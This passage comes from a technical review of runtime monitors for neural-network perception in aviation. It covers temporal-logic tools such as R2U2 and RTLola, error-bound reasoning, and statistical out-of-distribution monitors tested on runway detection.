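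The laser altimeter can be healthy only if the aircraft is descending, so the probability that it is healthy drops from 70% to about 3%, while the barometric altimeter's stays at about 91%. The diagnosis depends on probabilities that engineers have to supply. In another case, involving a magnetometer, the symptoms alone could not distinguish a sensor fault from a communication fault, so the model had to include an assumption about which was more common.

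#### The 2025 Rust version

A monitor can itself have bugs. In *Towards a Safe, Verified Runtime Monitor for Embedded Systems*, Aurandt, Jones and Rozier rewrote R2U2 in Rust, a programming language that prevents many of the memory errors possible in C, and wrote proofs for all its basic operators. The proofs uncovered several errors in the earlier software. In one, a queue with a single place always appeared empty. Two extra places in every queue had hidden such problems in the previous release.

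The new version of the monitor is also faster and uses less memory. Some operators that took several instructions now take fewer. For example, "or" went from four to one. The old "until" waited for both inputs even when one was enough to settle the verdict, but the new one returns a verdict as soon as it can. On four sets of formulas, processing was 1.5 to 10.5 times faster and the queues used between a third and two thirds of the previous memory. On a small 48 MHz microcontroller, a set of 16 to 35 formulas took 2.5 to 8 milliseconds per step, well within the 100 milliseconds available at ten samples a second.

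Finally, they used Verus, a tool that checks Rust code against stated conditions, to verify the code for 25 operators. Verus couldn't handle some operations, including calculations with decimal numbers, which a comparison such as "height below 30 m" would normally use, and the modulo arithmetic that the queue algorithm uses to wrap around. The proof also doesn't cover the compiler that turns formulas into instructions, so the team relied on extensive testing as well.

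### RTLola: equations over streams

RTLola, from the CISPA research centre in Germany, takes a different approach. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025), in *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring*, explain that its users write equations that compute output streams from input streams, and a "trigger" raises an alarm when a condition on those streams becomes true. The person requirement can be a counter:

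$$c_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if abort at step } t\\ c_{t-1}+1 & \text{otherwise, if } c_{t-1} > 0 \text{ or a person is detected below 30 m}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

with $c = 0$ before the first step and a trigger at $c_t \ge 11$. In the run without an abort, the counter starts at 1 at step 3 and reaches 11 at step 13, the same step at which the MLTL formula fails. It needs only one stored value, but the engineer has to work out the counting that the "eventually" operator does automatically.

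RTLola checks the equations before producing a monitor. If two streams each depend on the other's current value, neither can be computed first, so RTLola rejects the specification. A stream may depend on its own past values, as the counter does. The oldest value of a stream that any equation uses determines how much memory that stream needs.

Equations suit requirements that involve arithmetic. In *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2020), one check compares the current height with its average over the last two minutes and warns of a suspicious jump if the two differ by more than 50. If the units are metres, a steady climb at 1 m/s would also trigger the warning, because the average would lag 60 m behind the current height.

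The same work includes a geofence, a boundary that the aircraft must not cross. At each update, the monitor calculates where the line through the aircraft's last two positions meets the line through each side of the fence. Suppose the aircraft moves from (10, 10) to (30, 20), in metres on a local map, and one side runs from (0, 30) to (40, −10). The lines $y = 0.5x + 5$ and $y = 30 - x$ meet at about (16.7, 13.3). This point lies between the two positions and between the two ends of the side, so the aircraft has crossed the fence.

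When the team replayed a recorded flight of a large unmanned helicopter, the monitor detected all twelve crossings. It ran on an FPGA, used less than 600 bytes of memory and checked all twelve sides in parallel. But the printed equations count a crossing only if its latitude lies strictly between those of the last two positions. An aircraft flying exactly east or west has the same latitude at both positions, so it could cross without an alarm.

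### Why a monitor is easier to certify

A reader can find that gap by working through about a page of equations, but no one can find a perception network's blind spots by reading its weights. A monitor also restores the link between requirement and code that DO-178C relies on, because each observer in the tree corresponds to a word or phrase in the requirement.

Testing is also more conclusive. The person formula's verdict at any step depends on twelve yes-or-no values: whether a person was detected below 30 m at that step, and whether there was an abort at each of eleven steps. A computer can try all $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ combinations. Checking the software that implements the formula takes more work, but tools can do part of it. *Verified Rust Monitors for Lola Specifications* describes a compiler for Lola, RTLola's predecessor, that adds the conditions for a proof to the code it generates.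 In every benchmark, it either produced a verified monitor or exposed an error in the specification, although verification was slow.

The monitor also must not disturb the rest of the aircraft. R2U2 can read data without sending anything back, and on an FPGA it doesn't share a processor with the flight software. Changing a formula doesn't require rebuilding the circuit.

Volocopter, a German air taxi developer, tried RTLola within a normal aircraft development process. *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2024) describes four stages: recorded flights, simulation, the actual onboard hardware, and flight tests. Each stage delivered data in a different format, so a separate layer around the monitor translated it. The specification stayed the same throughout, so the earlier checks remained valid. One monitor tested whether a supplier's remote-control computer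 switched to its backup within 200 milliseconds of losing its main connection. Such results can serve as certification evidence. In the flight test, the monitor reported to the pilot's ground station but did not control the aircraft.

The monitor's inputs can still be wrong. In the person requirement, "person detected" comes from the neural network, so if the network misses someone, the one-second clock never starts.

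## What can a temporal-logic monitor guarantee about learned perception?

A temporal-logic monitor checks a requirement $\varphi$ against $\hat{x}$, the perception system's estimates of the aircraft's true states $x$ over time. If engineers have proved the monitor's software correct, its verdict is "true" exactly when $\hat{x}$ satisfies $\varphi$. But safety depends on whether $x$ satisfies $\varphi$, and the proof has no bearing on that unless something ties the estimates to the true states.

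Suppose a taxiing aircraft must always stay under 2 m from the centreline, and the camera system reads 0.7 m low.

| Sample | Estimated offset (m) | Estimated margin (m) | True offset (m) | True margin (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 2.4 | −0.4 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 2.6 | −0.6 |

The formula "always under 2 m" has a robustness value of 0.1 on the estimated offsets, so the monitor's verdict is "true", but the value on the true offsets is −0.6, which means the formula is false. The monitor's software has no bug, so verifying it further would not have prevented the error. *Predictive Zonotope Reduction* (Krsmanović, Kohn and colleagues, 2026) points out that most stream-based monitoring tools ignore measurement uncertainty, so they can give verdicts "with false confidence".

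### A guarantee with a condition

The two robustness values differ by 0.7 m, the same as the perception error. A general rule lies behind this, and it suggests a repair. Suppose the error never exceeds some bound $d$:

$$|\hat{x}_t - x_t| \le d \quad \text{at every step } t.$$

Suppose also that each predicate's margin changes no faster than the signal. The margin $2 - |y|$ does this, because moving the aircraft by 10 cm changes the margin by at most 10 cm. Then every estimated margin is within $d$ of the true one.

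The logical operators preserve that bound. "Not" only changes the sign. "And" and "always" take a minimum. Let the smallest true margin be $m$, and say it occurs at step $k$. The estimated margin at step $k$ is at most $m + d$, so the smallest estimated margin, wherever it occurs, is at most $m + d$ too. Swapping the true and estimated values in this argument gives the same limit in the other direction, so the two minima differ by at most $d$. The argument works equally well for the maximum in "or" and "eventually", and "until" combines minima and maxima. Going up through the formula one operator at a time gives

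$$|\rho(\varphi,\hat{x}) - \rho(\varphi,x)| \le d, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \rho(\varphi,\hat{x}) \ge d \;\Rightarrow\; \rho(\varphi,x) \ge 0.$$

If the estimates satisfy the requirement with a margin of at least $d$, the true states also satisfy it. The same $d$ works for every formula built from these predicates, however many operators it has and however long its intervals are.

Das, Monir and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems*, prove a more general version for continuous signals. If a predicate's margin can change $L$ times as fast as the signal, the required margin becomes $Ld$. For example, $L$ is about 3.3 when the position error is in metres and the margin is in feet. *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Average Space Robustness* (2016) cites an earlier theorem with the same idea, that the size of the robustness value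 never exceeds the disturbance needed to reverse the verdict.

### What the condition costs

With $d$ = 0.7 m, the monitor must require an estimated margin of at least 0.7 m, which means an estimated offset of no more than 1.3 m. The first two samples pass. The monitor raises the alarm at the third, where the estimate is 1.4 m and the aircraft is already 0.1 m outside the limit.

The rule is sound because every violation triggers an alarm. But when perception underestimates the offset by the full 0.7 m, an estimate of 1.3 m means the true offset is already 2 m, so the alarm gives no early warning. Leaving time to steer back requires a further margin for how far the aircraft drifts in the meantime. When perception is accurate, the alarm sounds 0.7 m before the limit, so the operator loses about a third of the permitted band to false alarms.

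Allowing for position errors in a monitor's limits can be impractical for landing, because the errors can reach hundreds of metres at long range and no useful limit could include a margin that large.

The rule also fails if the perception error exceeds the bound $d$. Suppose low sun makes the camera system read 1 m low instead of 0.7 m. An estimate of 1.2 m passes with a margin of 0.8 m, while the aircraft is actually 2.2 m from the centreline. The monitor does not react, because $d$ is a constant that engineers chose before the flight. The evidence for such constants is often weak even without a shift. In Li and colleagues' landing study, the perception contract had the same role as $d$, and some samples violated it.

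The repair works for position errors, which can be small enough for a margin to cover, but not for yes-or-no outputs. If "person detected" counts as +1 and "no person" as −1, a missed person is an error of 2. The predicate's margin never exceeds 1, so no reading of "no person" can be large enough to trust.

### Tracking the error more closely

A single error allowance does not capture how errors behave over time. *Cutting Corners on Uncertainty* (Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues, 2026) separates a sensor's constant calibration offset from the random noise in each measurement, and represents each as a symbol that can take any value from −1 to 1.

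Suppose another requirement limits the change in offset between samples to 0.5 m. At samples 3 and 4 the estimates are 1.4 and 1.7 m. With an allowance of 0.7 m either way, the true values lie between 0.7 and 2.1 m and between 1.0 and 2.4 m. Subtracting these ranges gives a change of anywhere from −1.1 to 1.7 m, so the monitor would have to raise an alarm. If the error is a constant offset $\Delta$, however, the change is

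$$(1.7 + 0.7\Delta) - (1.4 + 0.7\Delta) = 0.3 \text{ m},$$

exactly, and the requirement holds.

Random noise is harder to handle because every measurement needs a new symbol, and a monitor that adds up measurements would eventually run out of memory. Finkbeiner and colleagues therefore merge symbols as the monitor runs. Together the symbols describe a zonotope, a symmetric shape that contains every state consistent with the measurements. Merging replaces this shape with a slightly larger one that contains it and takes less memory, so the monitor still cannot miss a violation but will raise more false alarms. Krsmanović and colleagues reduced the false alarms on a simulated robot arm by choosing which merging method to use at each step.

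The alarm threshold can weaken this guarantee, and only a threshold of 0% rules out every missed violation. In Finkbeiner and colleagues' example, an industrial robot must not go beyond 4 m, and the alarm sounds only if more than 1% of the range of possible positions lies past that limit. If the range is 3.000 to 4.005 m, about 0.5% of it lies past the limit, so the alarm would not sound even though the robot might be beyond 4 m.

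This approach suits sensors whose maximum error is known from calibration. A neural network has no such specified limit, and if it mistakes a canal for the runway, the error can be almost any size.

### Bounds estimated from data

Several groups estimate the bound statistically instead. In *pacSTL*, Krasowski, Dietrich and colleagues (2025) compute lower and upper bounds on robustness that hold with a stated probability, and they apply the method to a simulated quadrotor flight and an encounter between ships. In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) use a network to predict robustness values from images. They then subtract an allowance set by conformal prediction, a way of choosing error bounds from held-out data. If the result is positive, the monitor certifies that the requirement is met.

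The tests used a simulated robot crossing a street among pedestrians, and overhead images drawn from recorded traffic. Each guarantee is at 90% confidence and covers either a single randomly chosen moment or, in the stronger form, a whole run. The table gives results for the version that predicts each temporal formula's value directly.

| Requirement | Time steps where it held | Certified, one-moment guarantee | Certified, whole-run guarantee |
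|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated crossing: clear ahead for 17 steps | 100% | 87.4% | 36.5% |
| Recorded traffic: clear ahead for 17 steps | 100% | 85.5% | 40.7% |
| Recorded traffic: three safety conditions for 5 steps | 34% | 2.6% | 0.0% |

A vehicle that had to stop whenever its monitor could not certify safety would hardly move under the conditions in the last row. The guarantee for the whole run is the relevant one for a landing, and it is the harder of the two to obtain.

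A monitor can also meet a 90% guarantee while misjudging many of the unsafe time steps, if those steps are rare. In the recorded traffic, one safety condition held at 96% of time steps. The monitor certified 85% of all steps as safe, and 98.5% of those certificates were right. But the wrong ones covered 32% of the unsafe steps.

The calibration and test runs also came from the same pool of recordings, which the guarantee requires. Hoxha and colleagues suggest more robust calibration methods for cases where geography or weather changes.

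### Requirements that no recording can settle

Even with a perfect trace, a monitor cannot reach a verdict on every requirement during a flight. In the standard scheme, which Mascle, Neider and colleagues describe in *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring*, the monitor reports that the trace so far has satisfied the requirement, violated it, or left it undetermined. It can report a violation of "always under 2 m" during a flight, but it cannot report that the requirement is satisfied until the flight is over. For "eventually abort", it can report satisfaction during the flight but not a violation.

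No finite recording can confirm or refute a requirement such as "whenever the network loses the runway, it eventually finds it again". If the network has lost the runway when the recording ends, it might find it in the next frame. If the runway is in view, the network might later lose it for good. Logicians call a formula monitorable if, after any beginning, some finite continuation would settle whether it holds. Mascle and colleagues report that 44% of the formulas in an earlier set of experiments were not monitorable.

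MLTL solves the problem by requiring deadlines. A monitor can always decide "finds it again within three seconds" by three seconds after the loss. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) relies on the same fact for signal temporal logic, where a finite trajectory is enough to decide any formula whose intervals are all bounded.

Mascle and colleagues keep the unbounded operators and grade the violations. For "the drone is always stable", the best grade means the drone is stable throughout, and the worst means it is never stable. A grade in between means it is unstable only finitely often. If the drone wobbles at take-off and then settles, an ordinary monitor permanently reports a violation. The graded monitor also reports that "always" has failed, but it rules out the worst grade once the drone has been stable. All the formulas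 in the earlier set become monitorable in this sense. But the monitor can't determine from a finite flight whether the wobbling is over for good, which an operator would probably want to know.

"Inconclusive" can also mean that the measurement is too uncertain. If the true offset may differ from the estimate by 0.7 m either way, an estimate of up to 1.3 m shows the aircraft is within the 2 m limit, and one above 2.7 m shows it is outside. Anything in between is inconclusive, including the last three samples in the example. Unlike with a deadline, waiting does not help here, so the designers have to decide what the aircraft should do. The rule derived above treats every inconclusive case as an alarm.

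### What a monitor can check without knowing the truth

*Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) explains that perception is hard to monitor because no correct answer is available on board to compare with the network's output, whereas in many systems a monitor can read the state it is supposed to check. A perception monitor can therefore find errors only indirectly, by comparing the output with other sensors, physical or other background knowledge, or the network's earlier outputs, or by examining the network's internal activity. Examining internal activity relies more on statistical methods than on logic.

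*A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems* collects examples of what such checks can cover. In it, Schirmer, Torens and colleagues from DLR, CISPA and Iowa State University extend the levels that aviation engineers already use in safety assessments.

| Level | What the monitor checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Item | One element, such as a sensor | The lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance, produces a value every second |
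| System | Related items together | Acceleration summed over a second matches the change in velocity |
| Aircraft | Outputs of several systems | After a command to climb, the altimeter shows a climb within one second |
| Mission | Whether the flight can achieve its aim | The aircraft passes waypoints A and B, in that order, before it reaches G |
| Operation | The rules for any flight | If an emergency helicopter enters the airspace, the aircraft starts a safe landing within 30 s |

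None of these requires knowing the true state of the world, and some apply directly to learned perception. In one system-level example, a possible landing site counts as an alternative only after the perception system has tracked it continuously for three seconds.

How much such checks catch depends on the error. Take the camera that reads 0.7 m low:

- **Range.** A check that the offset lies within the width of the pavement would catch an absurd value, but estimates between 0.5 and 1.9 m look normal.
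- **Consistency over time.** The estimates never change by more than 0.5 m between samples, so a limit of 1 m per sample would not catch the error either. A constant error cancels when the monitor subtracts one estimate from the next. Comparing those changes with the inertial sensors runs into the same problem.
- **Agreement between sensors.** Suppose a second sensor measures the offset to within 0.3 m. It would differ from the camera by at least 0.4 m, so a monitor that allows a difference of 0.3 m would raise an alarm at the first sample.

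Of the three checks, only agreement bounds the camera's error during the flight itself. If the second sensor's error is at most $e$ and the two readings differ by at most $c$, the camera's error is at most $c + e$. In the example, this bound is 0.6 m, regardless of the light or the training data. The monitor could use this bound as its $d$.

The value of a cross-check depends on the second sensor. If the aircraft has one that is accurate to 0.3 m, it could steer by that sensor and ignore the camera. If it has only satellite navigation accurate to 3 m, then $d$ is at least 3 m, which is more than the limit the cross-check is supposed to protect. Cross-checks are most useful for catching gross errors, such as a position computed from the wrong runway.

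### Logics for detected objects

STL works with a fixed list of signals, but the number of boxes a detector returns varies from frame to frame. Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL), which Dokhanchi and colleagues introduced in 2018, lets a formula refer to "every object in this frame" and to each object's class, confidence score and identity in later frames.

Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, give an example. Whenever a new object appears, the system must assign it a class within one second and then keep that class until the object disappears. The core of it, for an object $o$ that is still present in the next frame, is

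$$\Box\,\forall o:\; \text{class}(o,\,t+1) = \text{class}(o,\,t).$$

They link this requirement to the fatal 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected the pedestrian, but its software did not settle on one class for her and so could not predict her path. In a short sequence from a public driving dataset, a cyclist in the first two frames was labeled a pedestrian in the third. A frame-by-frame score would count at most one wrong label and would not show that the label had changed.

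TQTL cannot describe where objects are in relation to one another, so Hekmatnejad and colleagues add spatial operators to create Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL). Engineers can use STPL to require that objects do not "teleport" between frames, or that every three-dimensional box contains at least one lidar point. Checks like these do not need correct labels for comparison, and they exposed inconsistencies in public driving datasets' own labels, which people normally treat as correct.

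The extra expressiveness makes monitoring slower. Hekmatnejad and colleagues analyse recordings after the event and restrict the logic to forms that a computer can check in reasonable time. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) monitors TQTL and spatial formulas while the system runs, using object detectors in a driving simulator.

Flight would need different limits. A rule that a car's box must overlap with its position in the previous frame is reasonable on a road, but a distant runway is so narrow in the image that turbulence could move it by more than its own width between frames. The formulas also apply only to objects that the detector has reported, and no adjustment changes that. If the detector reports nothing, a statement about every object is automatically true. And if the network labels a canal as a runway in every frame, and the canal moves smoothly through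 the image as the aircraft approaches, the false detection passes every consistency test.

### Requirements written as reference images

Some conditions are difficult to express with boxes and coordinates. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lets the engineer supply a reference image instead. A pretrained encoder network turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and similar scenes tend to get similar embeddings. A predicate in Embedding Temporal Logic (ETL) is true if the current image's embedding lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a reference image's embedding. The temporal operators apply to these predicates as usual.

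In one example, the reference images show an object that a robot has not yet grasped, and the threshold $\varepsilon$ is 0.409. Over four frames, the distance grows from 0.327 to 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The last value exceeds the threshold by about 0.02, so "always not grasped" fails at the fourth frame, when the robot grasps the object.

Kapoor and colleagues compared ETL's verdicts with the true states in several settings. They used the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$.

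| Setting | F1 score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated car reaching or avoiding a place | 0.80 to 0.85 | None |
| Simulated robot arms, average of three tasks | 0.82 | 0.79 and 0.75 for two other embedding methods |
| Real robot arms, average of five tasks | 0.81 | 0.39 for a small vision-language model |

They also report that ETL agreed with the truth in more than 96% of the car's frames, but high agreement is easy to achieve when an event is rare. For the goal that the car had to reach, precision was 0.87, recall 0.83 and agreement 98.6%. Those figures imply that the car was at the goal in only about 5% of frames, so a monitor that never reported the goal would have agreed with the truth about 95% of the time. The F1 scores are a better guide, and they vary widely between tasks. The score was 0.59 on a block-sorting task and 0.53 on a real task with four phases.

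Designers of a safety monitor would normally accept more false alarms in return for fewer misses. Kapoor and colleagues offer a second way of setting $\varepsilon$ that does this. With probability of at least 90%, the predicate detects every moment in a new run at which the condition truly holds. For the car's goal, this raised recall to 0.93 and lowered precision to 0.79. The guarantee holds only if the new run comes from the same distribution as the calibration runs, and it covers a single predicate, not a formula that combines several. Hoxha and colleagues likewise describe ETL as having no certified coverage bounds.

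ETL also loses much of what makes a temporal-logic monitor attractive for certification. The operators are still simple, but the predicates depend on a trained network. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that people cannot fully interpret these predicates, and that the method works poorly when the encoder places different situations close together. Fog over a runway might cause the encoder to place "runway clear" and "vehicle on runway" closer together, just when distinguishing them matters most. Nobody has yet reported trying ETL on an aircraft.

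### The dispute over formal monitoring

Sceptics can argue that logic solves the easy part of the problem, because checking a requirement is simple given a trustworthy bound on the perception error, and without one the proof concerns the wrong trace. Cheng and colleagues add that specifications are usually incomplete, and that developers often define the conditions for a network only implicitly, through the data they collected. A formula cannot cover a hazard that nobody thought of, just as the first monitor that Torfah and colleagues learned for TaxiNet had no input for skid marks. Delay is also a concern, because an aircraft flying at 70 m/s travels more than 200 m during a three-second wait to confirm that an output is stable.

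Schirmer and colleagues favour formal languages but list several drawbacks. No single language covers every kind of property, most of the tools are academic, and engineers rarely learn the methods in training. A formula can also misstate the requirement it is meant to express. Schirmer and colleagues illustrate a requirement for an emergency landing site within one kilometre with a formula that sets the limit at 200 m, and a monitor would enforce the 200 m limit.

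The defenders' best argument for formal monitors is that handwritten ones are worse. Schirmer and colleagues implement the requirement that, within a second of a command to climb, three successive altimeter readings must increase. Their RTLola version takes 6 lines and their handwritten version takes 41. The handwritten version also mistakenly overwrites its record of whether the aircraft has climbed each time a new reading arrives, so it reports a violation if the aircraft climbs promptly and levels off before the second is up. Few readers would spot this mistake in 41 lines. Anyone writing a formula must also choose a deadline and a limit, and state the assumption about perception error as a number that others can test and dispute.

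The sceptics' main objection is right, but it applies to any monitor that reads the network's output, including a handwritten one. It is a reason to distrust the input and not a reason to prefer less precise rules. Temporal logic is on firm ground where the inputs come from assured sensors, or where the requirement concerns what the aircraft does after a detection. For the perception itself, a formula can include a further predicate for whether the image resembles the conditions in which engineers measured the error bound:

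$$\Box_{[0,4]}\big(\text{image familiar} \,\land\, 2 - |\hat{y}| \ge 0.7\big).$$

The logic handles this combination easily. But a statistical detector determines when "image familiar" is true, and only measurement can show how often that detector is wrong.

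## How well do statistical monitors detect unfamiliar images and wrong outputs?

A monitor that checks whether an image looks familiar learns its standard of familiarity from the training data. But familiarity is only a proxy for whether the network's output is correct, which is what matters during a landing.

### Three things a monitor can look for

A monitor can look for a departure from the ODD's stated limits, for an image unlike the training data (OOD) or for a wrong output (OMS). Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define the scope of a network $f$ as the set of inputs it gets right. If $\Omega(x)$ is the correct answer for input $x$, the scope is

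$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}.$$

Retraining the network changes this set even if the ODD and the training images stay the same.

One paper argues that researchers should judge a safety monitor by how many wrong outputs it rejects, and that out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is only a proxy for this. One problem with the proxy is that nobody can say where the training distribution ends. The paper's classifier was right 93.7% of the time on a standard set of small photographs. Brightening the photographs by factors of 2, 3 and 4 lowered this to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%, with no obvious point at which the pictures became OOD. But it is easy to check whether an output is right when the images are labelled.

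Even a perfect OOD detector would miss the errors a network makes on familiar images. Guérin and colleagues simulated such a detector by giving it the true labels, "familiar" or "unfamiliar", for the images in 27 test sets, and they paired it with two network designs. When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, the detector caught less than 93% of the network's errors in the median case. It did worse when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones.

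These percentages depend on the ratio of unfamiliar to familiar images in the test. Suppose a network is wrong on 6.3% of 10,000 familiar images and on all of 10,000 images of new objects. The perfect detector of unfamiliar images then catches 10,000 of 10,630 errors, or 94%. With only 1,000 images of new objects, it catches 1,000 of 1,630, or 61%. Unfamiliar images should be even rarer in airline service, so detecting them could be a much weaker proxy for detecting errors there than in the published tests.

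Even a perfect OOD detector rejects some correct outputs. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) shows the same effect for a whole control system, a simulated cart that balances a pole. Under many changes to gravity and the pole, the motion differed greatly from the training runs, but the controller still kept the pole upright.

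Dario and colleagues distinguish the three kinds of monitor by their inputs: the flight conditions for the ODD monitor, the image alone for the OOD monitor, and what the network computes from the image for the OMS monitor. Valentin and colleagues use "out of model scope" differently, to mean images that their check on internal features rejects.

### How the monitors work

The ODD monitor checks the landing cone's six numbers. For the OOD monitor, Dario and colleagues adapted the DLR flight test's check on brightness, saturation, entropy and edges. They fitted a curve to each property's distribution in the training images and set limits that cut off the extremes, for example the outermost 1%. The monitor rejects an image if any of the four values is outside its limits.

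The DLR team also used the Mahalanobis distance, which can catch an unusual combination of ordinary values. For a list of values $x$ with training average $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, it is

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}.$$

Suppose brightness and edges, each measured in standard deviations from its average, have a correlation of 0.8 in the training images. An image at +1.5 on both has a Mahalanobis distance of about 1.6. An image at +1.5 on brightness and −1.5 on edges has a distance of about 4.7, although neither value is extreme. Guérin and colleagues applied the same formula to a network's internal features. The method still needs a threshold, and it assumes that the training data form a roughly elliptical cloud.

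Box abstraction is simpler. The developers run the network on training images, record a list of internal numbers for each output, and store the smallest and largest value at each position in the list. For example, the lists (2, 5), (3, 7) and (4, 6) give a box that spans 2 to 4 in the first dimension and 5 to 7 in the second. The monitor would reject a new output with the list (3, 9) because 9 is above 7. To follow the data more closely, developers can divide the points into clusters and give each its own box.

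A single outlier can greatly enlarge a box: adding a point at (9, 1) to the example increases its area from 4 square units to 42. Guérin and colleagues found that training images the network gets wrong are often outliers, and they recommend leaving those images out. In their tests, this raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while precision stayed at about 68%. The gain is small, but it takes almost no extra work. Dario and colleagues also left out such images for their runway detector, and used the numbers from the layer just before its output.

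### The 2026 runway experiment

Dario and colleagues trained a small detector, YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 simulated images of 22 runways. They tested it on 2,212 simulated images of 79 other runways, with one runway in each image. They counted an output as wrong if the detector missed the runway or drew a false box, using a strict IoU threshold of 0.7.

They scored each monitor on three measures, each a share of all the images. The safety gain is the share where the detector is wrong and the monitor rejects its output. The residual hazard is the share where the detector is wrong and the monitor accepts its output. The availability cost is the share where the detector is right but the monitor rejects its output. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other three.

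| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| OMS | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD and OOD | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| ODD and OMS | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| OOD and OMS | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 18.0% |
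| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Using all three monitors cuts the residual hazard by almost half, but it also rejects 9.7% + 31.1% = 40.8% of the images, leaving 59.2% accepted. The output is still wrong for 10.5 / 59.2 = 17.7% of the accepted images, compared with 20.2% of all images without any monitor, a difference that a pilot who sees only the accepted outputs would hardly notice.

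Rejecting 40.8% of the images at random would have caught errors on 8.2% of all images, not far below the 9.7% that the monitors caught. On these undegraded images, the OOD monitor was barely better than chance, since the outputs were wrong for 21.5% of the images it rejected and 20.2% of images overall. Rejection by the OMS monitor was a real but weak sign of error, with wrong outputs for 38% of the images it rejected.

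Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another, because the safety gain from using them together nearly equals the sum of their separate gains. This is weak evidence, since the same would be true of three monitors that reject images at random. Dario and colleagues also acknowledge that availability is not yet good enough for safety-critical use.

The OOD monitor's false alarms are a sign of distribution shift. If its limits exclude the highest and lowest 1% of training values for each of four properties, it should reject at most 8% of images like those in the training set. It rejected 19.1%, probably because 79 new runways look different from the 22 in training.

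The OMS monitor cannot check an image in which the detector draws no box, because it reads internal numbers for each box. The detector's recall was 0.781 and its precision 0.869, which implies about 484 missed runways and 260 false boxes. Even if every false box was in a different image with a missed runway, 224 images would still have had no box, about half of those the detector got wrong. This estimate is rough because the reported figures don't quite agree. A recall of 0.781 would mean that the detector got at least 21.9% of the images wrong, slightly more than the reported 20.2%.

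#### Degraded images

In a second test, Dario and colleagues degraded the same 2,212 images in five ways, each at three strengths. Each cell in the table gives the results for small, medium and large degradation. The last three columns are for the OOD monitor alone.

| Degradation | Detector wrong (%) | Monitor rejects (%) | Residual hazard (%) | Availability cost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 28.1 / 45.1 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 98.3 / 100 | 4.3 / 0.5 / 0.0 | 57.2 / 53.7 / 39.5 |
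| Defocus | 24.6 / 42.1 / 61.6 | 34.0 / 100 / 100 | 17.3 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 26.7 / 57.9 / 38.4 |
| Fog | 24.2 / 26.1 / 29.3 | 40.0 / 78.6 / 94.7 | 15.3 / 6.2 / 1.2 | 31.1 / 58.7 / 66.6 |
| Frosted blur | 27.2 / 38.6 / 40.7 | 19.6 / 19.4 / 71.7 | 22.0 / 32.7 / 12.4 | 14.4 / 13.4 / 43.3 |
| Noise | 31.9 / 60.0 / 81.6 | 99.8 / 100 / 100 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 67.9 / 40.0 / 18.4 |

The residual hazard is zero in six of the fifteen cases, and in all six the monitor rejected between 99.8% and 100% of the images. Rejecting every image would also give a residual hazard of zero. Under light noise, the detector was still right on 68% of the images, but the monitor rejected nearly all of those correct outputs.

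When the monitor accepted a substantial share of the images, it did not select those the detector got right. In light fog, the detector was wrong on 25.5% of the accepted images, slightly more than the 24.2% without a monitor. Under medium frosted blur, the detector's error rate was almost twice as high as on clean images, but the monitor rejected about the same share. The four properties evidently reveal some kinds of degradation across a whole batch of images, but not which outputs are wrong.

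The OMS monitor did worse on heavily damaged images. Under the strongest noise, it caught errors in only 4.7% of all images and missed them in 76.9%, as would be expected if the detector often drew no box.

Dario and colleagues consider high rejection rates acceptable for degraded images because such images are rare. But fog is not that rare at many airports, and in medium fog the detector was right on 74% of the images. Whether it is reasonable to reject most of those depends on what takes over when the monitor rejects an image.

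#### Why there is no overall detection rate

These figures cover only five selected degradations, so none of them is a monitor's overall detection rate for unfamiliar images. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) points out that developers can measure a monitor's false alarm rate on familiar data, but that no representative sample exists of everything outside the intended scope. Developers can therefore compare monitors on particular datasets, but they cannot measure an absolute detection rate.

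Simple checks on known conditions are an exception. In an example from the same work, half of a system's out-of-scope uses occur because the vehicle is outside Germany, and a location check detects 99% of those, so it catches at least 49.5% of all out-of-scope uses. The 50% figure has to come from data or expert opinion.

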